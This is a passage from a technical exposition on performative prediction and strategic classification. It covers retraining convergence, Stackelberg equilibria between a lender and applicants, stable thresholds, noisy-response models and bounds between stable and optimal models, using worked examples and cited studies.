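| Neither (stable model) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| Applicants | 1.081 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.271 |

When applicants lead, they move least and face the steepest slope, and both sides do better than under either other arrangement. But these results depend on the bank's score having no constant. If the bank could refit a constant as well as a slope, it would cancel any shift that all applicants made together, so they would gain nothing by leading.

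Leading also requires applicants to act together. In the regression with a slope of 0.5 and a shift of 1, one applicant among thousands could move another unit and gain another 0.5, with almost no effect on the refitted slope. If everyone did this, the bank would lower the slope to 0.2 and each applicant would gain 0.40 in total. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling the applicants' combined action as a single player's choice. This assumption suits drivers who coordinate, or one large spammer, better than it suits loan applicants who have never met.

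### Logistic regression and learning

Zrnic and colleagues obtained a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes. In their model, only applicants in the negative class can move, again up to a fixed distance. They proved that neither side is worse off when applicants lead than when the bank leads. When the bank leads, applicants respond with the shift that is worst for the bank's loss, so the bank cannot do worse by following. When applicants lead, they can choose the same shift they would have made as followers. The bank's best response to that shift is the model it would have chosen as leader, so applicants can do at least as well as they would by following.

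Simulations with 100 artificial data points tested when the difference is strict. In the first set, each applicant had one feature, which averaged 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. The positive class made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the population, and applicants could move by up to 1 or 2. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and in each round the faster player updated 200 times for each update by the slower one.

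When the limit was 2 and the positive class was 10% or 50% of the population, both sides clearly did better if applicants led. The difference between the two equilibria vanished when the positive class was 90%, which left few applicants able to move, and in all three populations when the limit was 1. Even in these cases, both sides generally did better during the finite runs if applicants led.

The second set of simulations replaced the fixed limit with a quadratic cost of moving and gave each applicant two features. When this cost was low, both sides again did better if applicants led. Multiplying the cost by 20 narrowed the gap, which disappeared when the positive class was 90% of the population. The pattern was therefore not just a result of the fixed limit, but both sets of simulations used artificial data and players that followed programmed learning rules.

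The theory assumes only that applicants have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average result approaches that of the best single action they could have taken throughout. If the bank is slow, they need to do this only against the model currently in use, and simple trial and error is often enough. If the bank is fast, they must do as well as the best fixed action after taking the bank's reaction into account. This is harder because they have to learn from experience how their behaviour changes later models, without knowing the bank's loss function.

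Under these assumptions, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the bank can choose which side leads by changing how often it updates its model. A slow bank can test slightly altered models, observe its losses and adjust. Its average loss then approaches that of the performative optimum if the performative risk is convex (curved upwards like a bowl). If a fast bank fully refits its model between the applicants' moves, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which applicants lead. This second result also requires the applicants' actions to change smoothly with what they have observed.

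To choose its speed this way, the institution must know how quickly people adapt and be able to retrain much faster. An online platform that collects data constantly could plausibly do this, but a lender that waits years to learn who defaults could hardly do so. The theory also assumes that the applicants' speed is fixed. If both sides could choose their speed and both wanted to lead, each might try to be slower than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction at all.

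## When does repeated retraining reach a stable point?

In the loan example, repeated retraining brought the bank's slope close to the stable value within a few rounds, but the forecast in the example with no stable point never settled. Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining always settles if people react weakly enough to a change of model, relative to how sharply the loss function curves.

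### The convergence theorem

The condition uses three constants, ε, γ and β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, so that for any two models θ and θ′, the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. That distance is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ if, for every data point, it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. It is β-smooth if its gradient in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data point.

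Let G(θ) be the model that the institution gets by retraining on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues proved that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof is easiest to follow with a single parameter and no limits on its range:

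1. The populations induced by θ and θ′ are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart.
2. G(θ′) minimises the expected loss on D(θ′), so the gradient of that loss is zero there. Replacing D(θ′) with D(θ) moves the data by at most ε|θ − θ′|. By smoothness, the gradient at G(θ′) is then at most βε|θ − θ′|.
3. On D(θ), the gradient is zero at G(θ), and strong convexity makes it grow by at least γ per unit of distance from that point. Therefore γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| is at most βε|θ − θ′|.
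4. Dividing by γ gives the result.

If θ′ is the stable model, retraining doesn't change it, so each round multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. This is a linear rate of convergence. When the factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The same reduction can take 66 rounds when the factor is 0.9, and 688 when it is 0.99.

The coin example fits the theorem exactly. Its squared loss has β = γ, so the theorem's factor equals ε, which is 0.2. A forecaster who starts with the model 0.2 and retrains three times gets 0.24, 0.248 and then 0.2496. Each round cuts the distance to the stable value of 0.25 to a fifth of its previous size.

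Rescaling the parameters cannot make a problem satisfy the theorem's condition. As Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, doubling the scale of θ halves ε but doubles β/γ, so the product εβ/γ stays the same.

### What happens without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each assumption. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weakly people react. In their example, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. If the current θ is positive, so is the outcome, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, which moves the minimum to θ = 1, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even though θ = 0 is stable. Because the loss is linear in θ, a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end of the range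 to the other.

The smoothness counterexample uses a loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², and again has y = εθ. When C is large, retraining from θ = 2 leads to −1/(2ε), then back to 2, and so on forever. The kink lets a small change in the data cause a large change in the gradient.

Perdomo and colleagues use the squared loss (y − θ)² with the outcome y = 1 + εθ to show what happens when people react too strongly. The best fit to the data is the outcome itself, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. The threshold γ/β is 1. The table starts from θ = 0.

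| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 15 |
| Stable point | 2 | none | −1 |

With ε = 2 there is a stable point at −1, but retraining moves away from it from any other starting point.

These examples show that no assumption can be dropped from the theorem, but retraining can still converge when an assumption fails. The theorem does not cover the loan example, because the loss for an applicant with x = 0 is the same for every slope, so the loss is not strongly convex at every data point. Retraining still converges there as long as ε is below 2/s, which is 1.6 when s = 1.25.

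Above that value, the bank ends up alternating between two slopes. With ε = 2, applicants respond to a slope of 1 by shifting their features by 2, and the retraining rule s/(1 + ε²φ²) then gives 1.25/5 = 0.25. At a slope of 0.25 they shift by 0.5, and the rule gives 1.25/1.25 = 1. The bank's loss above noise alternates between 2.03 and 0.51, an average of 1.27. Ignoring the feature would reduce the loss to 0.78. The stable slope of 0.557 has a loss of 0.43, but retraining does not reach it.

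### Adding a penalty to make retraining converge

An institution can increase the curvature of its loss by penalising large parameters, a standard technique called regularisation. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the effect of regularisation when the average outcome has a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the prediction. His example is the time people spend watching a video, which is partly due to the video's quality and partly due to the platform promoting videos with high predicted watch times.

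If the average outcome is q + kθ, where θ is the prediction for a given video, and the squared loss includes an added penalty λθ², then each retraining replaces θ with (q + kθ)/(1 + λ). This converges whenever |k| is below 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any feedback strength k.

However, with the penalty, retraining converges to q/(1 + λ − k) rather than to the stable point of the original loss, q/(1 − k). In the last column of the table, where q = 1 and k = 2, retraining with a penalty of λ = 3 converges to 0.5, while the original stable point is −1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

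Hardt also shows how to find the original stable point without waiting for convergence. In the same column, the first two changes in θ are 1 and 2, so k = 2/1 = 2. The first refit, from θ = 0, gives q = 1, so the stable point is q/(1 − k) = 1/(1 − 2) = −1. This shortcut works only if the data are accurate and the reaction follows the assumed formula and stays the same over time. The loan example does not follow that formula, because its retraining rule is not linear in the deployed slope.

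### When a stable point exists

In several of these examples, a stable point exists but retraining does not find it. A stable point can exist under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one stable model exists if the set of permitted models is convex, closed and bounded, the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, however large. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Simon's argument about unbroken curves to models with many parameters.

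The case ε = 1 in the table has no stable point because θ can grow without limit. If the institution permitted only values from 0 to 10, retraining would raise θ to 10 and keep it there. The outcome would then be 11, and 10 would be the closest permitted forecast, so the model would be stable only because the institution set the limit at 10.

The forecast whose optimum is ½ has no stable point for another reason. Its outcome jumps at ½, so no finite ε limits the reaction. Accept-or-reject rules can also lack a stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* argues that jumps like the one at ½ are common wherever people act on a cutoff. It cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold get extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

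### The credit simulator

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the 18,357 credit records described earlier, in a setup where a bank used logistic regression to predict default. About 45% of the people had defaulted. Applicants could manipulate three of the ten features, and the researchers scaled all ten to have mean 0 and variance 1. They treated the records as the whole population, so there was no sampling error.

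Logistic loss alone is not strongly convex, so the researchers added a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the threshold γ/β was at most 0.027. Only one of the sensitivities they tried, 0.01, was below it. At that sensitivity, applicants barely react, since a weight of 1 makes them move a feature by only a hundredth of its standard deviation.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but did not converge when ε was large. The model's path could be seen in a version with only two features, both open to manipulation. With a small ε, the model moved to a stable point near the optimum, and with a large ε it oscillated.

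The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one step down the slope of the loss in each round instead of refitting completely. It also converged for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met the condition they had proved guarantees convergence for this method. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, at least for this dataset. But the simulation cannot show whether retraining would settle at a real bank, because every simulated applicant followed the same assumed formula and responded immediately and in full.

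### Limited data and gradual updates

A real institution sees a sample of applicants, not the whole distribution. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that retraining on the same number of fresh records each round never fully settles. Suppose the outcome is 1 + kθ plus noise with variance 1, and the institution fits θ to N records under squared loss. After many rounds, the average squared distance from the stable point approaches

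1/(N(1 − k²)).

With N = 100, the typical distance is about 0.12 when k = 0.5 and 0.32 when k = 0.95, so sampling error has a larger effect as the feedback approaches the threshold of 1. In this setting, the institution can remove the error in the long run by collecting more records each round or by increasing the penalty on changes from the previous model over time.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study models that learn from one record at a time. An institution can deploy the model after every update (greedy deployment) or only after many updates (lazy deployment). Both methods converge to the stable model under the conditions of the original theorem. They also prove that γ/β is the exact limit of the general guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on the full distribution.

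In their simulations, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly, and lazy deployment did better when they reacted strongly. On the credit simulator with ε = 100, far above the range where convergence is guaranteed, lazy deployment came much closer to the stable point and needed far fewer deployments. Fewer deployments suit a lender, because each one is slow and forces applicants to adapt again.

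### Is the difficulty only in retraining?

When εβ/γ exceeds 1, retraining can miss a stable model, and probably no efficient algorithm can find one in general. In January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when εβ/γ is only just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game is among the hardest of them. An efficient algorithm for finding approximately stable models would therefore make every problem in PPAD efficiently solvable, which is widely believed to be impossible.

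One of their constructions is simple. Let the loss be ½‖θ − z‖² and let every data point z equal g(θ), for some function g. Retraining then replaces θ with g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g, meaning a value that g leaves unchanged. Now take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This g has the same fixed points as T, but when λ is small, g barely moves θ and εβ/γ is barely above 1. Almost every θ is then nearly a fixed point of g, so an approximate solution must be very precise to be useful. How close to 1 the hard cases begin therefore depends on the required accuracy. If δ is the permitted error, the proof covers problems with εβ/γ up to 1 + δ/0.0147, or about 1.07 when δ = 0.001.

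They also proved a limit that does not rely on any unproved assumption. If an algorithm can learn how people react only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would produce from it, then in the worst case the number of trials it needs to find a stable point grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

When εβ/γ is at most 1, an algorithm can find a stable point in time that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy. It works even where retraining fails. For example, when the outcome is −θ, retraining flips the sign of θ forever, although 0 is stable. The same approach works when εβ/γ is very slightly above 1.

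These results concern the hardest possible distribution maps, and the maps in strategic classification have more structure. Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for a version of strategic classification in which the institution also sets the cost of manipulation, for example through audits and penalties. They leave open whether the standard version, in which costs are fixed, is also hard, and suspect that it may be easier. A bank therefore cannot conclude from this work that its own stable classifier is hard to compute.

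### Stability with a mixture of models

An institution can avoid the problem by using more than one model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* defines stability for a mixture, in which the institution picks a model at random from a list each time it makes a prediction. The person reacts to that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on all the data the mixture produces.

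The paper proves that any no-regret algorithm leads to a stable mixture of models. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. If an institution runs one for T rounds and then picks at random among the T models it deployed, the mixture is stable up to an error equal to the regret per round. The result holds for bounded losses and any distribution map, including maps with jumps. It does not show that any single deployed model, including the last, is stable.

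Ordinary retraining is not a no-regret algorithm. In the linear-loss example, a model that jumps between 1 and −1 has a loss of βε every round, while any fixed model would average zero on the same data. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, has no regret when the loss is strongly convex. In the forecasting example that has no stable point, this method starts with 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approaches ½. About half of the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, so no fixed forecast does better than ½ on the combined data. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, a form of gradient descent also works, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

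A mixture has drawbacks for a bank. Two identical applicants may face different rules. The definition also assumes that applicants react to the model picked from the mixture, not to the mixture as a whole, so applicants who prepare in advance have to know which rule they will face.

The method can also require many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, 2026) note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, their algorithm finds a stable mixture with error at most δ after roughly d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/δ. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required.

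The same work shows that if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and εβ/γ is at most 1, the institution can average the parameters of the models in this algorithm's mixture to get a single model that is stable to within δ.

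## What changes when the decision is accept or reject?

The convergence results so far need losses that change gradually with the model. A bank that approves or refuses loans may care instead about how many decisions it gets wrong, and each decision is either right or wrong. Accepting everyone above a threshold also changes applicants' incentives. In the loan example, everyone moved a little because every extra point of score was worth something. With a threshold, an applicant gains nothing by moving closer without reaching it, or by going beyond it.

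### A threshold example

Suppose applicants' original scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with score x is creditworthy with probability x. The bank accepts everyone who presents a score of at least τ. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit, so no one will raise their score by more than r = 0.2. Applicants less than 0.2 below the threshold raise their score to exactly τ, and everyone else keeps their original score. Raising a score does not make an applicant more creditworthy.

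The bank therefore ends up accepting everyone whose original score is at least a = τ − 0.2. (This assumes that τ is at least 0.2, as any sensible threshold here will be.) It makes two kinds of error:

- It accepts people who are not creditworthy. Their share of the population is the integral of 1 − x from a to 1, which is (1 − a)²/2.
- It rejects people who are creditworthy. Their share is the integral of x from 0 to a, which is a²/2.

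The sum is ½ − a + a², or 0.25 + (a − 0.5)². Putting τ − 0.2 in place of a gives the performative risk:

PR(τ) = 0.25 + (τ − 0.7)².

The optimal threshold is 0.7, with an error rate of 0.25. If nobody reacted, the best threshold would be 0.5, because the bank should accept anyone who is more likely than not to be creditworthy. The optimal rule adds 0.2 to cancel the movement, so the bank accepts the same people it would accept at 0.5 if nobody reacted.

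### A range of stable thresholds

Whether a threshold τ is stable depends on the data it induces. A fifth of the population now has a score of exactly τ. Their original scores ranged from τ − 0.2 to τ, so on average they are creditworthy with probability τ − 0.1. The band of width 0.2 just below τ is empty. The bank can compare τ with three kinds of alternative threshold on these data.

1. A threshold inside the empty band accepts the same people as τ, so its error rate is the same.
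2. A threshold just above τ rejects the whole group at τ. This lowers the error rate if fewer than half of the group are creditworthy, which means τ − 0.1 < 0.5, or τ < 0.6.
3. A threshold below the empty band accepts some people with original scores below τ − 0.2. This can lower the error rate only if some of them are more likely than not to be creditworthy, which means τ − 0.2 > 0.5, or τ > 0.7.

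No alternative does better when τ is between 0.6 and 0.7, so every threshold in that range is stable. The table gives some examples.

| Threshold τ | Share of the group at τ who are creditworthy | Error rate after applicants react | Best alternative on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2900 | Just above 0.50, error 0.2500 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2725 | Just above 0.55, error 0.2525 |
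| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2600 | None better |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.2525 | None better |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.2500 | None better |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.2600 | 0.50, error 0.2500 |

The optimal threshold is stable here, but so are worse ones. A bank with a threshold of 0.6 has an error rate of 0.26. On its current data, raising the threshold to 0.7 would increase the error rate to 0.29, because the bank would reject the group at 0.6 and everyone between 0.6 and 0.7. The rate falls to 0.25 only after people react to the new threshold.

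Stability in this example also depends on how the bank breaks ties. On the data induced by 0.65, a threshold of 0.5 has the same error rate of 0.2525, because no applicant falls between the two. If the bank switched to 0.5, applicants would react and the error rate would rise to 0.29. The stable thresholds persist under retraining only if the bank keeps its current rule whenever no other rule is strictly better.

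In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved the general result that the stable thresholds form an interval ending at the optimal one if the probability of a good outcome takes every value from 0 to 1 and the cost of moving is continuous. They saw this as an argument for stable rules, since the lower thresholds in the interval are easier for applicants to meet.

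### When some people do not react

These thresholds are stable because of the empty band, which exists only if everyone within reach of the threshold moves. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) asked what happens if a randomly chosen share p of the population never changes its features. These people might not know the rule, or might refuse to game it.

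Let p = 0.1 in the example. For the 90% who react, the error rate is 0.25 + (τ − 0.7)² as before. The others keep their original scores, so for them the same calculation with no movement gives 0.25 + (τ − 0.5)². The performative risk is the weighted average:

PR(τ) = 0.25 + 0.9(τ − 0.7)² + 0.1(τ − 0.5)².

This is lowest at τ = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, where the error rate is 0.2536. The optimum has hardly changed, but no threshold is stable any longer, for one of two reasons depending on τ.

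Suppose first that τ is above 0.5. The band just below τ now contains only people who did not react, and their scores are still accurate. Those with scores between 0.5 and τ are more likely than not to be creditworthy, so the bank would make fewer errors if it lowered its threshold a little to accept them. It would still accept the people who moved up to τ. So τ is not stable.

Now suppose that τ is 0.5 or lower. The people who moved up to τ had lower original scores, so fewer than half of them are creditworthy. A slightly higher threshold would exclude all of them at almost no cost, so τ is not stable in this case either. (At τ = 0 nobody needs to move, but the bank would still do better by rejecting people with low scores.)

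The optimal threshold of 0.68 is not stable, for the first reason. On the data it induces, a threshold of 0.5 appears to lower the error rate from 0.2536 to 0.2504. If the bank switched, people would move up to 0.5 and the error rate would rise to 0.2860.

### How retraining behaves

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that retraining in such a population cycles. In the example, suppose the bank chooses among thresholds in steps of 0.01 and starts at 0.50. A crowd of mostly uncreditworthy people gathers at 0.50, so the bank raises the threshold to 0.51 to exclude them. The crowd follows, and the bank raises the threshold again. As the threshold rises, the crowd contains more people with good original scores, so excluding it becomes less useful. The bank also rejects more creditworthy people who did not react. At 0.60, it does better to return to 0.50 and accept these creditworthy people, and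 the cycle starts again. The average error rate over the cycle is about 0.271, compared with 0.254 at the optimum.

With very small steps, the turning point is where the two possible improvements are equal:

0.9(0.24 − 0.4τ) = 0.1(τ − 0.5)².

The left-hand side is the gain from excluding the crowd, and the right-hand side is the gain from returning to 0.5. The solution is about 0.597. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p.

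| Share who do not react | Optimal threshold | Error rate at the optimum | Retraining from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.2500 | Rises to 0.600 and stays |
| 0.01 | 0.698 | 0.2504 | Rises to 0.600 and returns to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.680 | 0.2536 | Rises to 0.597 and returns to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.2600 | Rises to 0.583 and returns to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.520 | 0.2536 | Rises to 0.548 and returns to 0.5 |

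The optimum changes gradually as p increases, but stability disappears as soon as p is above zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulation with 100,000 people, half in the positive class, with features centred on 1, and half in the negative class, with features centred on 0. Retraining converged when everyone reacted, but it oscillated substantially even when p was very close to zero. They concluded that perfect best responses are an unreliable basis for studying retraining.

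This conclusion is right about exact stability, but the bank may gain very little by leaving a nearly stable threshold. With p = 0.1, a bank with a threshold of 0.6 can lower its error rate on the current data by at most 0.001, by switching to 0.5. The two thresholds give different decisions only for the 1% of people who did not react and have scores between 0.5 and 0.6. In a sample of 10,000 applicants, the standard error of the comparison is also about 0.001, so the bank could easily miss the difference. If the bank changed its threshold only for an improvement of more than 0.001, it would raise it from 0.50 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01 and then stop. The cycle therefore depends on the bank acting on even the smallest improvements.

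### Why the earlier existence result does not apply

Perdomo and colleagues' existence theorem requires finite sensitivity and a continuous, convex loss. The threshold example has finite sensitivity. If everyone reacts and the bank raises τ by a small amount δ, the fifth of the population at the threshold moves up by δ. A further share δ of the population, who would have moved up by about 0.2, now stay where they are. The average movement is therefore at most about 0.4δ, and smaller if some people do not react.

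The loss violates the theorem's conditions. Each decision has a loss of 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the threshold can switch a person's loss from one to the other. When a fifth of the population has exactly the same score, such a change can switch the loss for all of them at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an example in which limiting sensitivity does not guarantee that a stable classifier exists.

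Gradient descent fails for the same reason. It requires the slope of the error rate at the current threshold, but the error rate has no slope there because it jumps.

### Do people really pile up at thresholds?

The same pile-up at the threshold τ occurs beyond this example. If applicants know the rule, respond optimally, and face a cost that rises with the distance they move, none will move past the threshold, because stopping there gets the same decision at lower cost, or move only part of the way, because that adds a cost without changing the decision. So each applicant either stays put or moves exactly to the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that the resulting distribution either matches the original or has a jump at the threshold.

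Two common adjustments to the model do not solve the problem. Letting costs vary between people changes who moves but not where they move to. If people respond only approximately optimally, some will overshoot, which spreads out the pile, but there will still be a gap below the threshold because nobody will move only to stop just short of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a tension between micro and macro, in which a precise and plausible account of individuals produces an implausible population.

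Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the prediction with three real datasets. The first contained FICO credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, but the distribution of scores appears continuous, with no spike at 620 and no gap below it.

The second was restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds its displayed ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant just below a rounding point could gain half a star with a few fake reviews. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Anderson and Magruder (2012) found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, but they found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.

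The third dataset had a jump. New York's high school exit exams have score cutoffs that matter to students, teachers and schools. Teachers marked their own schools' exams until reforms to the grading process. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. In the published version, they estimated that inflating a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. The jumps disappeared after the reforms, although students still had the same reasons to pass. Teachers knew the cutoff and could set the score exactly, but a student who studies harder cannot choose to get exactly the pass mark.

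The exam data are the most informative of the three because they show the same cutoffs with and without people who could control the score. The other two cases are harder to interpret. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and information besides the FICO score, which would make any bunching of scores at a cutoff harder to see. A smooth distribution of Yelp ratings could mean that restaurants manipulate them imprecisely or that few restaurants manipulate them at all.

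The field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues gives more direct evidence about individuals. Participants used an app that imitated a digital lender, and they earned a reward if it guessed that they had a high income. When the researchers showed them the rule's coefficients, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. When the researchers did not explain the rule, participants often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Their responses were less precise than the standard model assumes.

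### Noisy responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore proposed a model of imperfect applicants, which they call noisy response. Each applicant misjudges the classifier's parameters by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and then responds optimally to the classifier they believe they face. With a single threshold τ, an applicant who misjudges it by η moves to τ + η if the move is worth its cost. Some applicants move further than they need to, and others move but are still rejected. The noise could represent poor information, but it could also represent imperfect control, which can remain even when the rule is public.

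The noisy-response model applies noise to the target rather than to the final features so that nobody makes a move that costs more than acceptance is worth. If random noise shifted the features themselves, some people would end up so far from where they started that their move would exceed that limit.

Noise of this kind spreads out the pile and fills in the gap. The error rate on a fixed set of data then changes smoothly with the threshold used to classify them, and the data people produce change smoothly with the deployed threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this property aggregate smoothness. They proved that it guarantees at least one locally stable classifier, meaning one at which the slope of the error rate is zero or which no small change would improve. In their proof, a small gradient step turns each classifier into a new one that depends continuously on the original, so Brouwer's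 fixed-point theorem implies that the step leaves some classifier unchanged. Adding people who never react preserves the smoothness under mild conditions, so the locally stable classifier no longer disappears when p rises above zero.

Local stability is weaker than stability. When everyone responds perfectly in the threshold example, every threshold from 0.6 upwards is locally stable. A bank at 0.8, for example, would benefit from lowering its threshold to 0.5, but small reductions have no effect because nobody is left just below 0.8.

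In the threshold example with noise, a fully stable threshold does exist. Keep p = 0.1 and let σ = 0.1, so that applicants typically misjudge the threshold by about 0.1. At a stable threshold, exactly half of the people who present a score of τ must be creditworthy, since otherwise the bank would gain by moving the threshold slightly. Two groups present that score:

- People whose original score was τ and who stayed there are creditworthy with probability τ. They include those who never react, those who think they have already passed, and those who think the threshold is out of reach. Their density is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.523 = 0.570.
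- People who moved up to τ because they judged the threshold correctly are creditworthy with average probability τ − 0.1. Their density is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.989 = 0.718, where 3.989 is the density of the noise at zero.

The condition is therefore

0.570(τ − 0.5) + 0.718(τ − 0.6) = 0,

which gives τ ≈ 0.556. Retraining from 0.5 produces thresholds of 0.547, 0.555 and 0.556, and then stays there. Without the noise, the same population would have kept the bank in its cycle.

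The noise also lowers the optimal threshold, from 0.68 to about 0.555. About half of the people who aim for the threshold now underestimate it and fall short, so the bank needs a smaller margin against those who succeed. This fits a more general theorem of Jagadeesan and colleagues about a single threshold. The theorem covers all populations in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, nobody loses acceptance when the threshold falls, and reactions do not depend on true creditworthiness beyond what the original features reveal. Under mild assumptions, the optimal threshold among these populations is highest when people best respond perfectly. A bank that wrongly assumes perfect responses will therefore set its threshold too high.

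In their simulation, noise with a variance of 0.1 greatly reduced the oscillations during retraining when some people did not react. They chose normally distributed noise mainly for convenience and say that other smooth distributions would work too. The smooth FICO and Yelp data are consistent with noisy response, but equally consistent with many other models.

### What later work has settled

The stable mixtures of models from the previous section remove some of the difficulty, because they allow the distribution map to jump. But the proof in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* requires a no-regret algorithm that does not randomise its choices. Such algorithms exist for convex losses, but not in general for a count of errors. If an opponent can predict the algorithm's next yes-or-no answer, the opponent can make it wrong every time, while the better of "always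 yes" and "always no" is wrong at most half the time.

In the example with p = 0.1 and no noise, no mixture of thresholds is stable. When the bank deploys any threshold other than 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 would make fewer errors on the resulting data. A threshold of 0.5 therefore beats every mixture that includes another threshold. If the bank uses 0.5 alone, a slightly higher threshold beats it.

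A bank could fit its scores with a convex loss, such as logistic loss, and use the mixture result for that loss. The mixture would then be stable in the sense that no other model predicts repayment better, as measured by that loss. A different rule might still make fewer wrong decisions on the same data.

The hardness results of Anagnostides and colleagues mostly concern a different case, losses for which a stable model exists but may be hard to find. Much remains open for accept-or-reject decisions. In 2024, Kabra and Patel listed classification losses among the open problems for their analysis of retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers people who see only the final decision, not the model's parameters. Thresholding can then make the sensitivity infinite, and according to the paper, researchers have not yet studied this setting widely.

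## How far apart can the two be?

An institution that retrains until its model stops changing will have a stable model, so it needs to know how much worse than the optimum that model can be. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly. But this guarantee can be vacuous, and a stable model can even be the worst one available.

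### The distance bound

The theorem uses the sensitivity ε and the strong convexity γ from the convergence theorem, plus a third constant, L_z, which limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the loss of any permitted model changes by at most L_z. Every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The proof takes four steps. Let d be the distance between the two models.

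1. On the data that θ_PS induces, θ_PS has the lowest loss. By strong convexity, the loss of θ_PO on those data is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. The performative risk of θ_PO is no higher than that of θ_PS. So θ_PO has a higher loss on the stable model's data than on its own data, by at least γd²/2.
3. Those two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the loss of θ_PO differs between them by at most L_zεd.
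4. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

For strategic classification, Perdomo and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss. Suppose the loss also changes by at most L_θ per unit of θ, and ε is small enough for their convergence theorem to apply. Retraining then leads to a classifier whose performative risk exceeds that of the Stackelberg equilibrium by at most

2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ.

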